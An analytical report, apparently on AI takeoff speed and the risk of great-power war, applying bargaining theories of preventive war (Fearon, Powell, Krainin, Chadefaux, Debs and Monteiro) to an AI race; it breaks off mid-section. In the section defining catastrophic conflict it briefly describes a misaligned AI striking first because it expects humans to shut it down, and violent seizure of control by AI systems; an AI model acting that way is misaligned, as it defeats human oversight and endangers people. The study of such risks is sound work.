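# Is the risk of catastrophic conflict highest at intermediate speeds of AI takeoff?

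## The question and the terms it needs

People who study AI and international security disagree about how the speed of AI progress affects the chance of war. One view is that the danger is greatest at intermediate speeds. If AI improves very gradually, rivals can keep up with one another and nobody has much reason to attack. If it improves almost overnight, a rival may have a strong reason to attack but no time to do so. If it improves over months or a few years, a government could see that it was falling behind, work out what it stood to lose, and still have time to attack.

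Oscar Delaney comes close to this view in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), where he considers whether China would sabotage an American attempt to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. He writes that if the transition to ASI is too fast, China may not see it coming, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A transition that takes months to years probably gives China time to notice and respond.

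His remark is narrower than the claim about war. Delaney is collecting arguments, not all of which he endorses, and he uses this one to support the premise that Chinese leaders would realise in time what American superintelligence meant for them. That they would then attack is a separate premise in his essay. His trade-off implies a peak in the risk of war only if leaders who notice would often attack, some of those attacks would become catastrophic, and this would happen less at other speeds. He casts the United States as the leader only for simplicity. The same logic holds with the roles reversed, or with Russia in China's place, and he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

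### Takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it. The takeoff duration is the time this transition takes, so a fast takeoff has a short duration. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems can do AI research, so each generation can help build the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this cycle are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. They leave open whether superintelligence would then arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

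The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the classes with the same time scales.

| Takeoff | Duration | Projects taking off at the same time | What people can do meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Probably several | Negotiate treaties, train experts, build new institutions |
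| Moderate | Months or years | One or several | Apply the institutions and tools they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost certainly one | At most carry out a simple plan prepared beforehand |

The boundaries are loose. A chapter later, Bostrom allows a fast takeoff to take weeks and counts a takeoff as slow only if it takes "many years". He also thought a slow takeoff improbable and expected a takeoff, if one happened, to be explosive.

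Bostrom expects turbulence in a moderate takeoff, as individuals and groups jockey for position, but this is not quite the middle-speed claim. His example is domestic unrest, in which cheap digital workers flood the labour market over several years and laid-off workers protest until governments raise benefits or guarantee an income. He says that similar trouble could arise in a slow takeoff, and that upheaval might either spoil a well-planned response or make radical solutions possible. He singles out the moderate case for the opening it may give small groups to wield outsized influence. He comes closer to the middle-speed claim when he discusses who could intervene. If intelligence agencies were already watching for a takeoff, he writes, the host state or a dominant foreign power could nationalise or shut down a project that showed signs of starting a moderate one, whereas a fast takeoff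 would leave hardly any time for a meaningful reaction. He presents this as an option for states, not a forecast of war. Elsewhere in the book he adds that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

### Rate, gap and warning time

When people say AI is moving "fast", they may mean any of three quantities, which do not necessarily change together.

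The most obvious is the rate of capability growth, or how much better the best systems become in a month or a year.

Growth can also widen the gap between rivals. Delaney stresses that there is no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week early gives a country supremacy; if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. The worry is a gap wide enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The size of the gap depends on the rate of growth, the leader's head start, how easily others can copy or steal the work, and whether growth speeds up along the way. In an example from Bostrom, two projects each need a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months ahead. Each takes nine months to reach the point where the AI itself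 drives most of its further improvement, and three months to do the rest. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches that point, and may be able to shut the follower down. Bostrom puts the American and Soviet lags on six strategic technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, at between one and sixty months. Lags of that size would be decisive in a fast takeoff but would matter fairly little in a slow one.

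Warning time runs from the moment a rival could recognise what is happening to the moment when acting no longer helps. The rival has a window, a period in which it can still act to its advantage before its position worsens. It can use the window only if its reaction lag, the time it needs to notice a shift, decide, and mount an attack, is shorter than the window. Otherwise it faces a fait accompli, a change completed before it can respond. Warning time can be much shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom thinks a government might keep a moderate takeoff secret, and a two-year takeoff hidden for twenty months, for example, would leave rivals four months of warning. Warning time can also be much longer than the takeoff, because an outsider who believed a project was close to success might intervene before the takeoff had begun.

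The argument that risk peaks at intermediate speeds relies on a different quantity at each end. Slow takeoffs are supposed to be safe because the gap between the leader and its rivals stays small, and very fast ones because rivals have little warning. But speed alone may not determine either quantity. If spies can steal the leader's models as soon as they are finished, even rapid growth may open no gap worth fighting over. If everyone expects a sudden takeoff years in advance, its suddenness gives no protection, because rivals can attack beforehand.

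### Preventive and preemptive attack

A power shift is a change in each side's chance of winning a war, or in what each side could gain from one. It favours the rising side at the declining side's expense. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A preemptive attack responds to a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike.

The usual test for whether an attack is preemptive or preventive is how imminent the threat is. *The War of Fog*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the legal dispute over the Bush administration's policy, gives the standard examples. Israel's attack in 1967 was preemptive because Arab forces were already drawn up for battle, while Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was preventive. The editorial adds that Bush officials saw no real difference between the two.

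The distinction between prevention and preemption is worth keeping for AI, although much of the writing blurs it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, warns of "pre-emptive war" to stop an adversary from reaching superintelligence, which is prevention under the definitions here. The motive for preventive attack depends directly on how fast and how far the balance of power will shift, while the motive for preemption depends on what each side expects the other to do in the coming days. A preventive motive can also create a preemptive one, because a rising side that expects a preventive attack has a reason to strike first.

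### Why rivals fight when both lose by it

None of this yet explains why two sides would go to war. Fighting takes lives and money from both, so both would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war would produce. The political scientist James Fearon made this puzzle central to the modern study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the losses to their soldiers and citizens, and asked why sensible governments that take those losses into account would fail to reach a bargain.

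In his example, two people are dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each of them. Many splits give both more than $30, and both would be better off with any of these than with fighting. So neither a grievance nor a power shift is enough by itself to explain a war, because the parties could adjust the split.

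Fearon finds two convincing reasons why bargaining fails. One is private information. If each person is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that. Talking does not easily fix this, because each has a motive to exaggerate their strength and hide their plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese could not just announce how good their army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. AI probably makes the problem of private information harder to solve. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, or how capable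 a company's internal models are.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which bears more closely on takeoff speed. The rising side cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a deal that both sides prefer to war fails. Suppose the example now lasts ten days, with a fresh $100 each day, and a fight on the first day decides who gets all of it. Fighting is worth $480 to each person, which is an even chance of $1,000, less the $20. Both would prefer an even split every day, which would bring each of them $500. But if one of them is certain to win any fight from the second day on, that person will then have no reason to keep sharing, and the other can see this in advance. Even an offer of the entire first $100 doesn't help much, because the declining person can fight on the first day for a gamble worth $480.

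Neither side in this account is mistaken or especially aggressive. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not expect a later attack. AI could make this fear extreme, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier treaty without suffering for it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that a rival's superintelligence is not in itself worth fighting over. If anyone could give a credible guarantee of a share in the benefits, it would look very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war.

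Fearon mentions a third possibility, an issue the parties cannot divide, such as who sits on a throne. He finds it less convincing because one side can usually compensate the other with money or other concessions.

### The possible shapes

In this report, "risk" means the chance of catastrophic conflict over the whole takeoff, including the period just before it when rivals can see it coming. Annual risk can rank takeoff speeds differently. For example, a thirty-year takeoff with a 1 percent chance of war each year has a total risk of about 26 percent, while a two-year takeoff with a 10 percent chance each year has a total risk of 19 percent.

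Risk might rise steadily with speed. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues along these lines in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). He says governments today show restraint largely because they will have to deal with one another again and can punish bad behaviour. Anyone who got far enough ahead could escape punishment, and those behind might decide to fight before that happened. He adds that rapid change gives governments more to hide and makes serious errors of judgement more likely. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, notes that a very fast takeoff could give adversaries less time to adapt and so open windows of vulnerability. The formal theory of war partly supports this view, since Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Many people in AI safety also regard slow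 takeoff as safer, but they mostly have in mind accidents and loss of control rather than war.

It is easy to argue the opposite, that risk falls as speed rises, because a very fast takeoff is over before anyone can fight about it, while a slow one leaves decades in which something can go wrong. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a slow takeoff might bring mass unemployment and unrest well before AI surpasses people, and that the public might learn to dismiss warnings. The essay still concludes that slow takeoff is safer on the whole.

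The curve might also be nearly flat, with very low risk at every speed. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, decisive victory over a great power would remain extremely hard even with AI that matched or outdid human planners, so preventive and preemptive wars over AI should be unlikely. This conclusion holds only to the extent that policymakers share the assessment, because a government can start a war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that the rival would never have gained.

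Finally, risk might be nonmonotonic, rising with speed over part of the range and falling over another, with a peak in the middle. The argument is that a faster takeoff increases the motive to attack but reduces the opportunity. Even so, the peak could fall outside the range of realistic speeds. If opportunity disappears only when a takeoff lasts a few days, and real takeoffs last at least a year, then risk rises with speed across the whole realistic range. "Middle" is also vague. Delaney's "months to years" covers both ten weeks and five years, and a government could do far more in five years than in ten weeks.

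### What counts as catastrophic conflict

Catastrophic conflict here means war between major powers, any use of nuclear weapons, or a violent seizure of control over a state or the world, whether by people or AI systems. The parties may be governments, AI laboratories or the systems themselves. Rendall and colleagues describe how people and a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) could each have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. The people would fear the AI gaining the upper hand, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down.

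The definition excludes nonviolent takeovers. These could be just as bad for those who lose by them, so a very fast takeoff would not be safe just because it carried a low risk of conflict.

Smaller clashes fall outside as well, but they are probably the likeliest way in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Delaney lists what such sabotage might involve, from the mildest step to the most severe:

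- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power grids
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, to destroy electronics across a continent

He thinks each step much less likely than the one before. China would probably start near the top of the list, which would leave time to negotiate before all-out war. Missile strikes on American soil would already come close to war between major powers, and the last two steps are catastrophic by definition. A dispute that began elsewhere could also turn into one of these conflicts. Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and expect an AI race to raise the chance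 that a crisis there leads to war.

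## Why the size, speed and persistence of a power shift matter

In Fearon's ten-day example, one person goes overnight from an even chance of winning a fight to certain victory. Few real shifts in power are so large or sudden. The example doesn't show how large and how fast a shift must be before the declining side would rather fight than bargain.

The danger of war comes from a change in the balance of power that both sides can see coming, not from an unequal balance alone. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, an essay on how scholars came to treat war as a failure of bargaining, explain that in this theory power affects who gets the better deal but not how likely war is. A weak state can concede what it would expect to lose in a war. So a country that has led in AI by a steady margin for years gives its rivals less reason to attack than a country that is about to pull ahead.

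### Powell's condition

Powell worked out how large the change has to be. In his model, two sides divide a flow of benefits, such as the income from a territory, in each period. Neither side can commit to a future division. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share of all future benefits, but fighting destroys some of them. The amount each side could lock in changes over time, and both know how it will change.

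Powell deliberately leaves out private information, because some wars break out as uncertainty decreases. In the late 1930s, Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they could not satisfy him, which made war more likely. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

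To illustrate the condition, suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ, so a benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now. With δ = 0.96, all present and future benefits are together worth 1/(1 − δ) = 25. The winner of a war takes all of this except a fraction d, which the fighting destroys. With d = 0.2, the war destroys 5 and leaves 20.

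Call the rising side's chance of victory p(0) this year and p(1) next year. If the two sides fight now, their expected shares are:

- rising side: p(0)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)
- declining side: (1 − p(0))(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

If the rising side starts with a one-third chance of winning, it can expect 6.7 from a war and the declining side can expect 13.3. Peace would save the other 5 that a war would destroy.

The rising side would like to buy the declining side off. The most it can hand over this year is the whole year's flow, which is worth 1. From next year on, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken as much as it could then win by fighting, since it would fight rather than accept less. Its best credible offer is therefore worth:

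1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − p(1)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)]

The declining side fights if war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

(δp(1) − p(0))(1 − d) > d

Bargaining fails when the rising party's expected winnings from war grow in one period (the left side) by more than the share of the benefits that peace saves (the right side).

If the rising side's chance of winning goes from one third to one half, its best offer is worth 15.4 to the declining side, compared with 13.3 from fighting, so the two can reach a deal. If its chance goes to two thirds instead, the best offer is worth only 12.2, and the declining side fights. The rising side cannot offer more, because the offer already includes all of the first year's benefits.

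Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, interprets the condition more simply. No division can satisfy both sides if the amount the declining side could lock in today plus the present value of what the rising side could lock in tomorrow exceeds the total to be divided. In the example, these amounts are 13.3 and 12.8, which add up to 26.1, more than the total of 25.

For very patient sides, δ is close to 1 and the condition reduces to:

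Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of victory, so Δ must exceed d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2), that chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single step.

Patience makes war easier to start here, although it usually helps people cooperate. The declining side can be sure only of this year's concession, and a patient side cares little about one year compared with all the years after it.

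The threshold depends heavily on how much a war would destroy. It is about 5 percentage points if war destroys 5 percent of the benefits, 11 points if it destroys 10 percent, and 50 points if it destroys a third. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of victory cannot rise by more than 100 points. In this model, even the prospect of total subjugation would not justify starting a war that both sides expected to ruin most of what they were fighting over. The prospect of a limited strike that would destroy little is much more dangerous, because a modest shift could justify it and the strike might then escalate.

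### Other conflicts with the same structure

The same mechanism can operate when neither side is gaining power in the long run. Powell finds it in Fearon's model of civil war, where a government is usually strong but occasionally weak. When the government is weak, it would like to buy the rebels off with concessions lasting several periods. The rebels expect it to recover soon and take the concessions back, so they fight while it is weak.

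Powell also uses his condition to explain preemptive war. Suppose a side wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if its rival does. A side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so risks a shift of 2f against itself in one move. Patient sides cannot keep the peace if 2f(1 − d) > d. With d = 0.2, this means f must be more than 12.5 percentage points. AI that made surprise attacks more effective could therefore cause a war even between countries whose AI was equally good and improving equally fast.

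Some people expect that only one country will be able to hold superintelligence, but Powell's argument implies that this would not be a separate reason for war. The two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and both would prefer this to fighting because it avoids the damage. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### Were past shifts large enough?

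Ordinary economic growth is unlikely to produce a shift of 25 points in one year. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth move military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he added that realistic values are very hard to choose for such a simple model.

Growth rates are also only a rough guide to the chance of victory, because a small advantage might greatly change the odds when two armies are evenly matched.

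Shifting power may still explain great-power wars if the shift continues for long enough. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) examines shifts that play out over many periods. Powell had already studied a shift in which the rising side's chance of winning grows by the same amount in each of several periods, but his condition compared each period's step with the cost of war. By that test, twelve yearly steps of 5 points seem harmless if the threshold is 25 points, but a declining side that looks ahead would care about the total shift of 60 points.

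### Shifts that last for years

Krainin's extension takes the whole shift into account. Suppose it lasts T years and leaves the rising side with a chance of victory p(T). To keep the peace, the rising side can hand over at most the entire flow for those T years, and after that whatever it could not win by fighting. With Powell's payoffs, the declining side cannot get enough from peace if:

(δᵀp(T) − p(0))(1 − d) > d

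For T = 1 this is Powell's condition again. A longer shift can guarantee war with a much smaller yearly change. With d = 0.2, a discount factor of 0.96 and a starting chance of one third, as before, the rising side's chance has to grow by 82 percent in a one-year shift to guarantee war. If the shift lasts twelve years, growth of about 9 percent a year is enough.

| Length of the shift | Yearly growth that suffices for war | Chance of victory at the end | Total rise |
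| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 82% | 61% | 27 points |
| 2 years | 38% | 63% | 30 points |
| 5 years | 17% | 72% | 38 points |
| 8 years | 12% | 81% | 48 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 88% | 54 points |
| 12 years | 9% | 95% | 62 points |

The growth rates are relative to the current chance. At 9 percent a year, the rising side's chance grows by about 3 percentage points in the first year and 8 in the last, so no yearly gain comes close to 25 points.

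Krainin concludes that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist. He connects this with power transition theory, which traces major wars to a challenger's long rise.

This only partly answers Powell's worry that real shifts are too small. The twelve-year shift still requires an average gain of about 5 points a year, which may also be more than differences in economic growth can produce. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the benefits instead of a fifth, an average gain of just over 3 points a year over the same period would be enough.

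The length of the shift is also limited. With the same numbers, a steady shift lasting fourteen years or more cannot meet the condition, because the rising side would need a chance of victory above 100 percent. If the two sides start out even, the limit is about seven years.

Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose both sides expect power to stay level for ten years and then jump. The declining side does best to attack just before the jump, because its chance of winning does not fall while it waits and both sides meanwhile enjoy benefits that fighting would have destroyed. By the same logic, a government that expected a sudden AI takeoff in ten years would have little reason to attack now and a strong reason to attack just before the takeoff, provided it could tell when that would happen. If its position was already getting worse each year, its chance of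 winning would fall while it waited, and it might attack sooner.

### The same yearly rate or the same total

A different comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. A total shift in power that causes war if it happens in one year does not generally cause war if it is spread over ten.

In the example above, when the rising side's chance went from one third to two thirds in one year, its best offer was worth 12.2, and the declining side preferred the 13.3 it could expect from war. If the same rise takes place in ten equal yearly steps, the rising side can hand over the whole flow for ten years, which is worth 8.4 today, and what it can credibly leave to the declining side after that is worth another 7.8. The total of 16.1 is more than 13.3, so the rising side can keep the peace by offering less than this maximum.

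The word "generally" matters because the rise may not be spread evenly over the ten years. If nearly all of it came in the seventh year, the declining side would have as much reason to fight just before that year as in the one-year case.

The two comparisons hold different things fixed. A longer shift at the same yearly rate is more likely to cause war because the total shift is bigger. But if the total is fixed, a longer shift makes war less likely, because the rising side has more time to compensate the declining side. The table shows both effects, since the yearly growth needed for war falls as the shift gets longer, while the total rise needed goes up.

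The right comparison for AI depends on what a slower takeoff would change. If the leader ends up with the same advantage over its rivals either way, a slower takeoff weakens their motive to attack. If rivals use the extra time to catch up, the leader's final advantage shrinks and the motive weakens further. But if the leader pulls ahead at the same yearly rate for longer, a slow takeoff could give its rivals more reason to attack than a short one.

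Speed also has only a small effect on the motive for war over the durations people usually discuss for AI. With a fixed total and the same numbers as before, an instantaneous shift has to exceed 25 points to cause war, and a shift lasting two years has to reach 30. A two-week takeoff and a two-year takeoff would therefore create nearly the same motive if they led to the same gap. The threshold becomes much higher only when the shift takes most of a decade. If the risk of war differs a lot between the two takeoffs, the main reason must be something else, such as the size of the gap or the time available for an attack.

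Impatient leaders would be more sensitive to speed. Suppose they discount the future by 20 percent a year, perhaps because they may soon lose office. The rising side's chance would then have to rise from one third to 73 percent in one year or 91 percent in two, and no steady shift taking three years or more would be enough. These thresholds are not forecasts. Lake and Wan regard doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to bargaining theory, and a frightened government could badly overestimate how much power it was about to lose.

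A long contest can also lead to war even without a shift in power. Powell points out that most models of war treat deterrence as free, although a state has to keep paying for it. If the cost is high enough, a state may prefer to fight one war to try to remove the threat for good. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship if it continued indefinitely. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work. A slow takeoff could create the same problem if rivals had to spend heavily for decades to keep up.

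### Bargaining over the shift itself

So far, this section has treated the shift in power as outside both sides' control. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states can negotiate over it. A rising state whose future strength would provoke a war can give up some of that strength in advance.

In each of his model's two periods, two sides bargain over a territory and over a stock of resources, such as weapons, that determines who would win a war. He proves that they never fight if they can divide these resources freely, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. A state's promise to behave well later is not credible by itself, but giving up weapons leaves the state less able to break its word.

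In the earlier example, a rising side whose chance of victory would otherwise reach two-thirds could agree to stop at one half. The declining side could then get up to 15.4 from peace and would have no reason to fight. The rising side would also gain, since it could get at least 9.6 from the agreement but only 6.7 from a war now. On Chadefaux's account, a large and rapid shift cannot by itself explain a war between two states. Something must also have made negotiating over the shift impossible or not worthwhile.

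States do sometimes negotiate in this way. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would soon overtake Britain's, and some observers compared the tension between them to that between Britain and Germany before 1914. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, and Chadefaux reports that this involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his country's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Cuban missile crisis also ended with a bargain over weapons that were about to change the balance of power.

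These cases show that such bargains are possible, but not how often they work. One of Chadefaux's examples is the French order of 30 July 1914 to withdraw troops ten kilometres from the German border, which did not prevent the war. He argues that successful restraint is more common than it looks, because states often hold back without a formal agreement, and a shift that never happens leaves no record. This is plausible, but the lack of records makes it hard to test.

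Chadefaux discusses several obstacles himself, and some of them look serious for AI.

A state can scrap ships, but it cannot give up knowledge, experience or morale. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because these strengths mostly make material forces more effective, so a state can still reduce its power by cutting those forces. By this reasoning, an AI leader could reassure its rivals by shutting down data centres, even though its researchers would keep their knowledge. That would work only while advanced AI needed large amounts of hardware that outsiders could count.

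Some capabilities also come in large steps. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it becomes the vulnerable side. Powell calculates that when two states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass, a step causes trouble only if it raises the chance of victory by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. This is the same threshold as before. If AI gave its owner a decisive advantage only after reaching some level of ability, that last step would be hard to divide in a bargain.

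Another obstacle is that a state's power and wealth may have the same source. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Similarly, an AI model that designs weapons may also do profitable research. Chadefaux shows that when benefits and power are the same thing, war becomes possible if the two sides value the future differently. The worst combination is a patient declining side, which wants a large share now to protect its later position, and an impatient rising side, which refuses to give it that share.

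Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. If the United States led China in AI, the two countries would fit that description. He warns that it is hard to observe how much governments discount the future, and the suggestion remains untested.

Other countries complicate any bargain between two rivals, because a state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against everyone else. Chadefaux shows this in a simple model with three states and no alliances. If concessions to one neighbour would leave the middle state too weak against the other, it may prefer to fight. For example, an American government might accept limits on AI to calm China only if it was not worried that the limits would weaken it against other countries.

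Domestic politics can also obstruct agreements to limit a country's power. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed the London Naval Agreement, a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Many right-wing politicians and the army regarded this as treason, and he was the target of an assassination attempt. Even a leader who survives such opposition cannot guarantee that a successor will keep reducing the country's power on schedule.

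Chadefaux's proof also assumes that both sides know everything relevant, including how much power each concession removes. Rivals in AI would have to agree on which chips, models or research to limit, and then find a way to verify compliance. The governments that met in Washington negotiated over fleets that took years to build and were easy to count. A takeoff lasting a few months would leave far less time to negotiate, so speed may raise the risk of war by preventing this kind of bargain, even where it barely changes the motive to attack.

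## Why a very fast shift may leave no time to fight

A takeoff that leaves no time to negotiate may also leave no time to attack. In Powell's model, the declining side knows how power will shift and can start a war in any period. But a real government takes time to react, and the shift may be over before it can act.

### The reaction lag

Suppose a government needs four months to notice that a rival's takeoff has begun, three months to convince its leaders, one month to decide, and four months to prepare an attack. Its reaction lag is a year. In a two-year takeoff, the government would have another year in which to strike. In a six-month takeoff, officials would still be trying to convince their leaders when the takeoff ended. These figures are invented, and each step could take much more or less time.

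Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, because their security probably won't keep out a capable state, but he is less confident that China would draw the right conclusions. A larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might concentrate on other designs and miss what was happening. Even perfect espionage would reveal only the current state of the research, and predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

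The time needed for a decision depends on what leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected a large advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

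A gradual takeoff can delay a decision too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Delaney adds that even the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development is fuzzy. The leader could expand its data centres and training runs in steps each too small to provoke a response.

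The lag therefore varies. A government might take years to react to slow change but only weeks to react to something alarming, especially if it had prepared its plans and forces in advance. If it could react that quickly, a takeoff would have to be very short to rule out an attack.

### Windows and haste

In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposes that war becomes more likely as the relative power of states fluctuates more. These fluctuations create windows of opportunity, which are fading chances to attack, and windows of vulnerability, which are periods of growing exposure to attack by others. A declining state often faces both at once.

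A window opens when one state's economy or armed forces grow faster than its rival's, or when alliances change. It closes when the rising side's new strength is in place. The declining side can sometimes remove the danger by building up its own forces or finding allies, but both take time.

Van Evera also describes how a closing window makes diplomacy worse. A state that wants to settle its disputes before its power fades may cut negotiations short and miss a deal the two sides could have reached. It may also have no time to warn its opponent, who then underestimates its willingness to fight. He finds both problems in the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939.

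Haste suggests that the risk of war could rise with takeoff speed over much of the range and then fall abruptly. If the reaction lag is five months, a six-month window allows less diplomacy than a five-year window but still leaves time for an attack, while a four-month window is too short for one.

Real windows are rarer than leaders think. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, discusses five conditions that make war more likely, including false optimism about its outcome, fluctuating power, and an advantage for whoever strikes first. He argues that only false optimism is common today, but that policymakers often believe the other four exist when they don't. In his lecture notes he quotes Bismarck, who said that to wage preventive war is to "commit suicide from fear of death".

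Leaders' fears may therefore not match the timing of a takeoff. They could believe their chance to fight was disappearing years before a takeoff, or when no takeoff was coming. They could also fail to recognize that chance during a real takeoff until it had passed.

### When the rising side chooses to arm

Powell and Krainin assume that both sides can foresee the shift in power. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make and may be able to hide.

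Their model again has a rising side and a declining side. The rising side decides whether to pay for a military programme that will make it stronger in the next period. The declining side cannot observe this decision directly. It receives a signal, then either attacks or offers a peaceful division of the benefits. The signal contains evidence of arming only if the rising side has armed, and even then only with some probability, so a lack of evidence does not prove that the rising side hasn't armed.

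A simplified example with Powell's numbers shows how this works. All present and future benefits are worth 25, and war destroys a fifth of them. The rising side has a one-third chance of winning a war now, and a programme that costs 2 would raise that chance to two thirds next year. Suppose also that the declining side makes the offers and gives only as much as it must to avoid war.

| Outcome | Declining side gets | Rising side gets, before the cost of any programme |
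| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace, and the rising side does not arm | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| War before any programme is complete | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Peace, and the rising side arms in secret | 11.9 | 13.1 |

If the declining side can see everything, it would attack if the rising side armed, because war is worth 13.3 to it and peace with a known programme is worth at most 12.2. The rising side would pay for the programme and gain nothing, so it does not arm, and peace holds.

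This result changes what Powell's model implies. A shift large enough to make war worthwhile also makes the threat of war credible, which should deter the rising side from starting a visible programme of that size. A programme with only a small effect would not be worth a war, so the rising side could complete it openly, and peace would hold in both cases.

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that evidence of a programme appears in time. If the declining side attacked only when it had evidence, the rising side would arm, because it would have an even chance of gaining 6.4 at a cost of 2. But if the rising side is sure to arm, the declining side should attack even without evidence. If the declining side is sure to attack, the rising side would waste its money by arming, and if the rising side is sure not to arm, the declining side has no reason to attack.

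In this case, each side's choice has to be uncertain in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. The rising side sometimes attempts a fait accompli, and the declining side sometimes attacks without evidence. The next table shows the results, including those for a war that destroys only a tenth of the benefits.

| | War destroys 20% | War destroys 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
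| Suspicion needed to attack without evidence | 78% | 35% |
| Chance that the rising side arms | 88% | 52% |
| Chance of attack when no evidence appears | 38% | 44% |
| Total chance of war | 65% | 59% |
| Chance of war with a rising side that has not armed | 5% | 22% |

When war would bring smaller losses, the rising side is more cautious, but the declining side is readier to act on suspicion. The total chance of war falls slightly, and the chance that the declining side attacks a state that is not arming rises more than fourfold. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude from their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

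The percentages come from a game in which the rising side has one chance to arm and an attack always stops it. They are not forecasts, because real governments do not set their odds of going to war this precisely. They are useful for comparing secrecy with openness. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a chance of detection above about 69 percent would deter the programme, and there would be no war.

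### When rivals expect a sudden takeoff

A short programme gives the declining side fewer opportunities to discover it through spying, and less time to react if it does. This may make war less likely, but it doesn't follow that a fast enough programme would rule war out.

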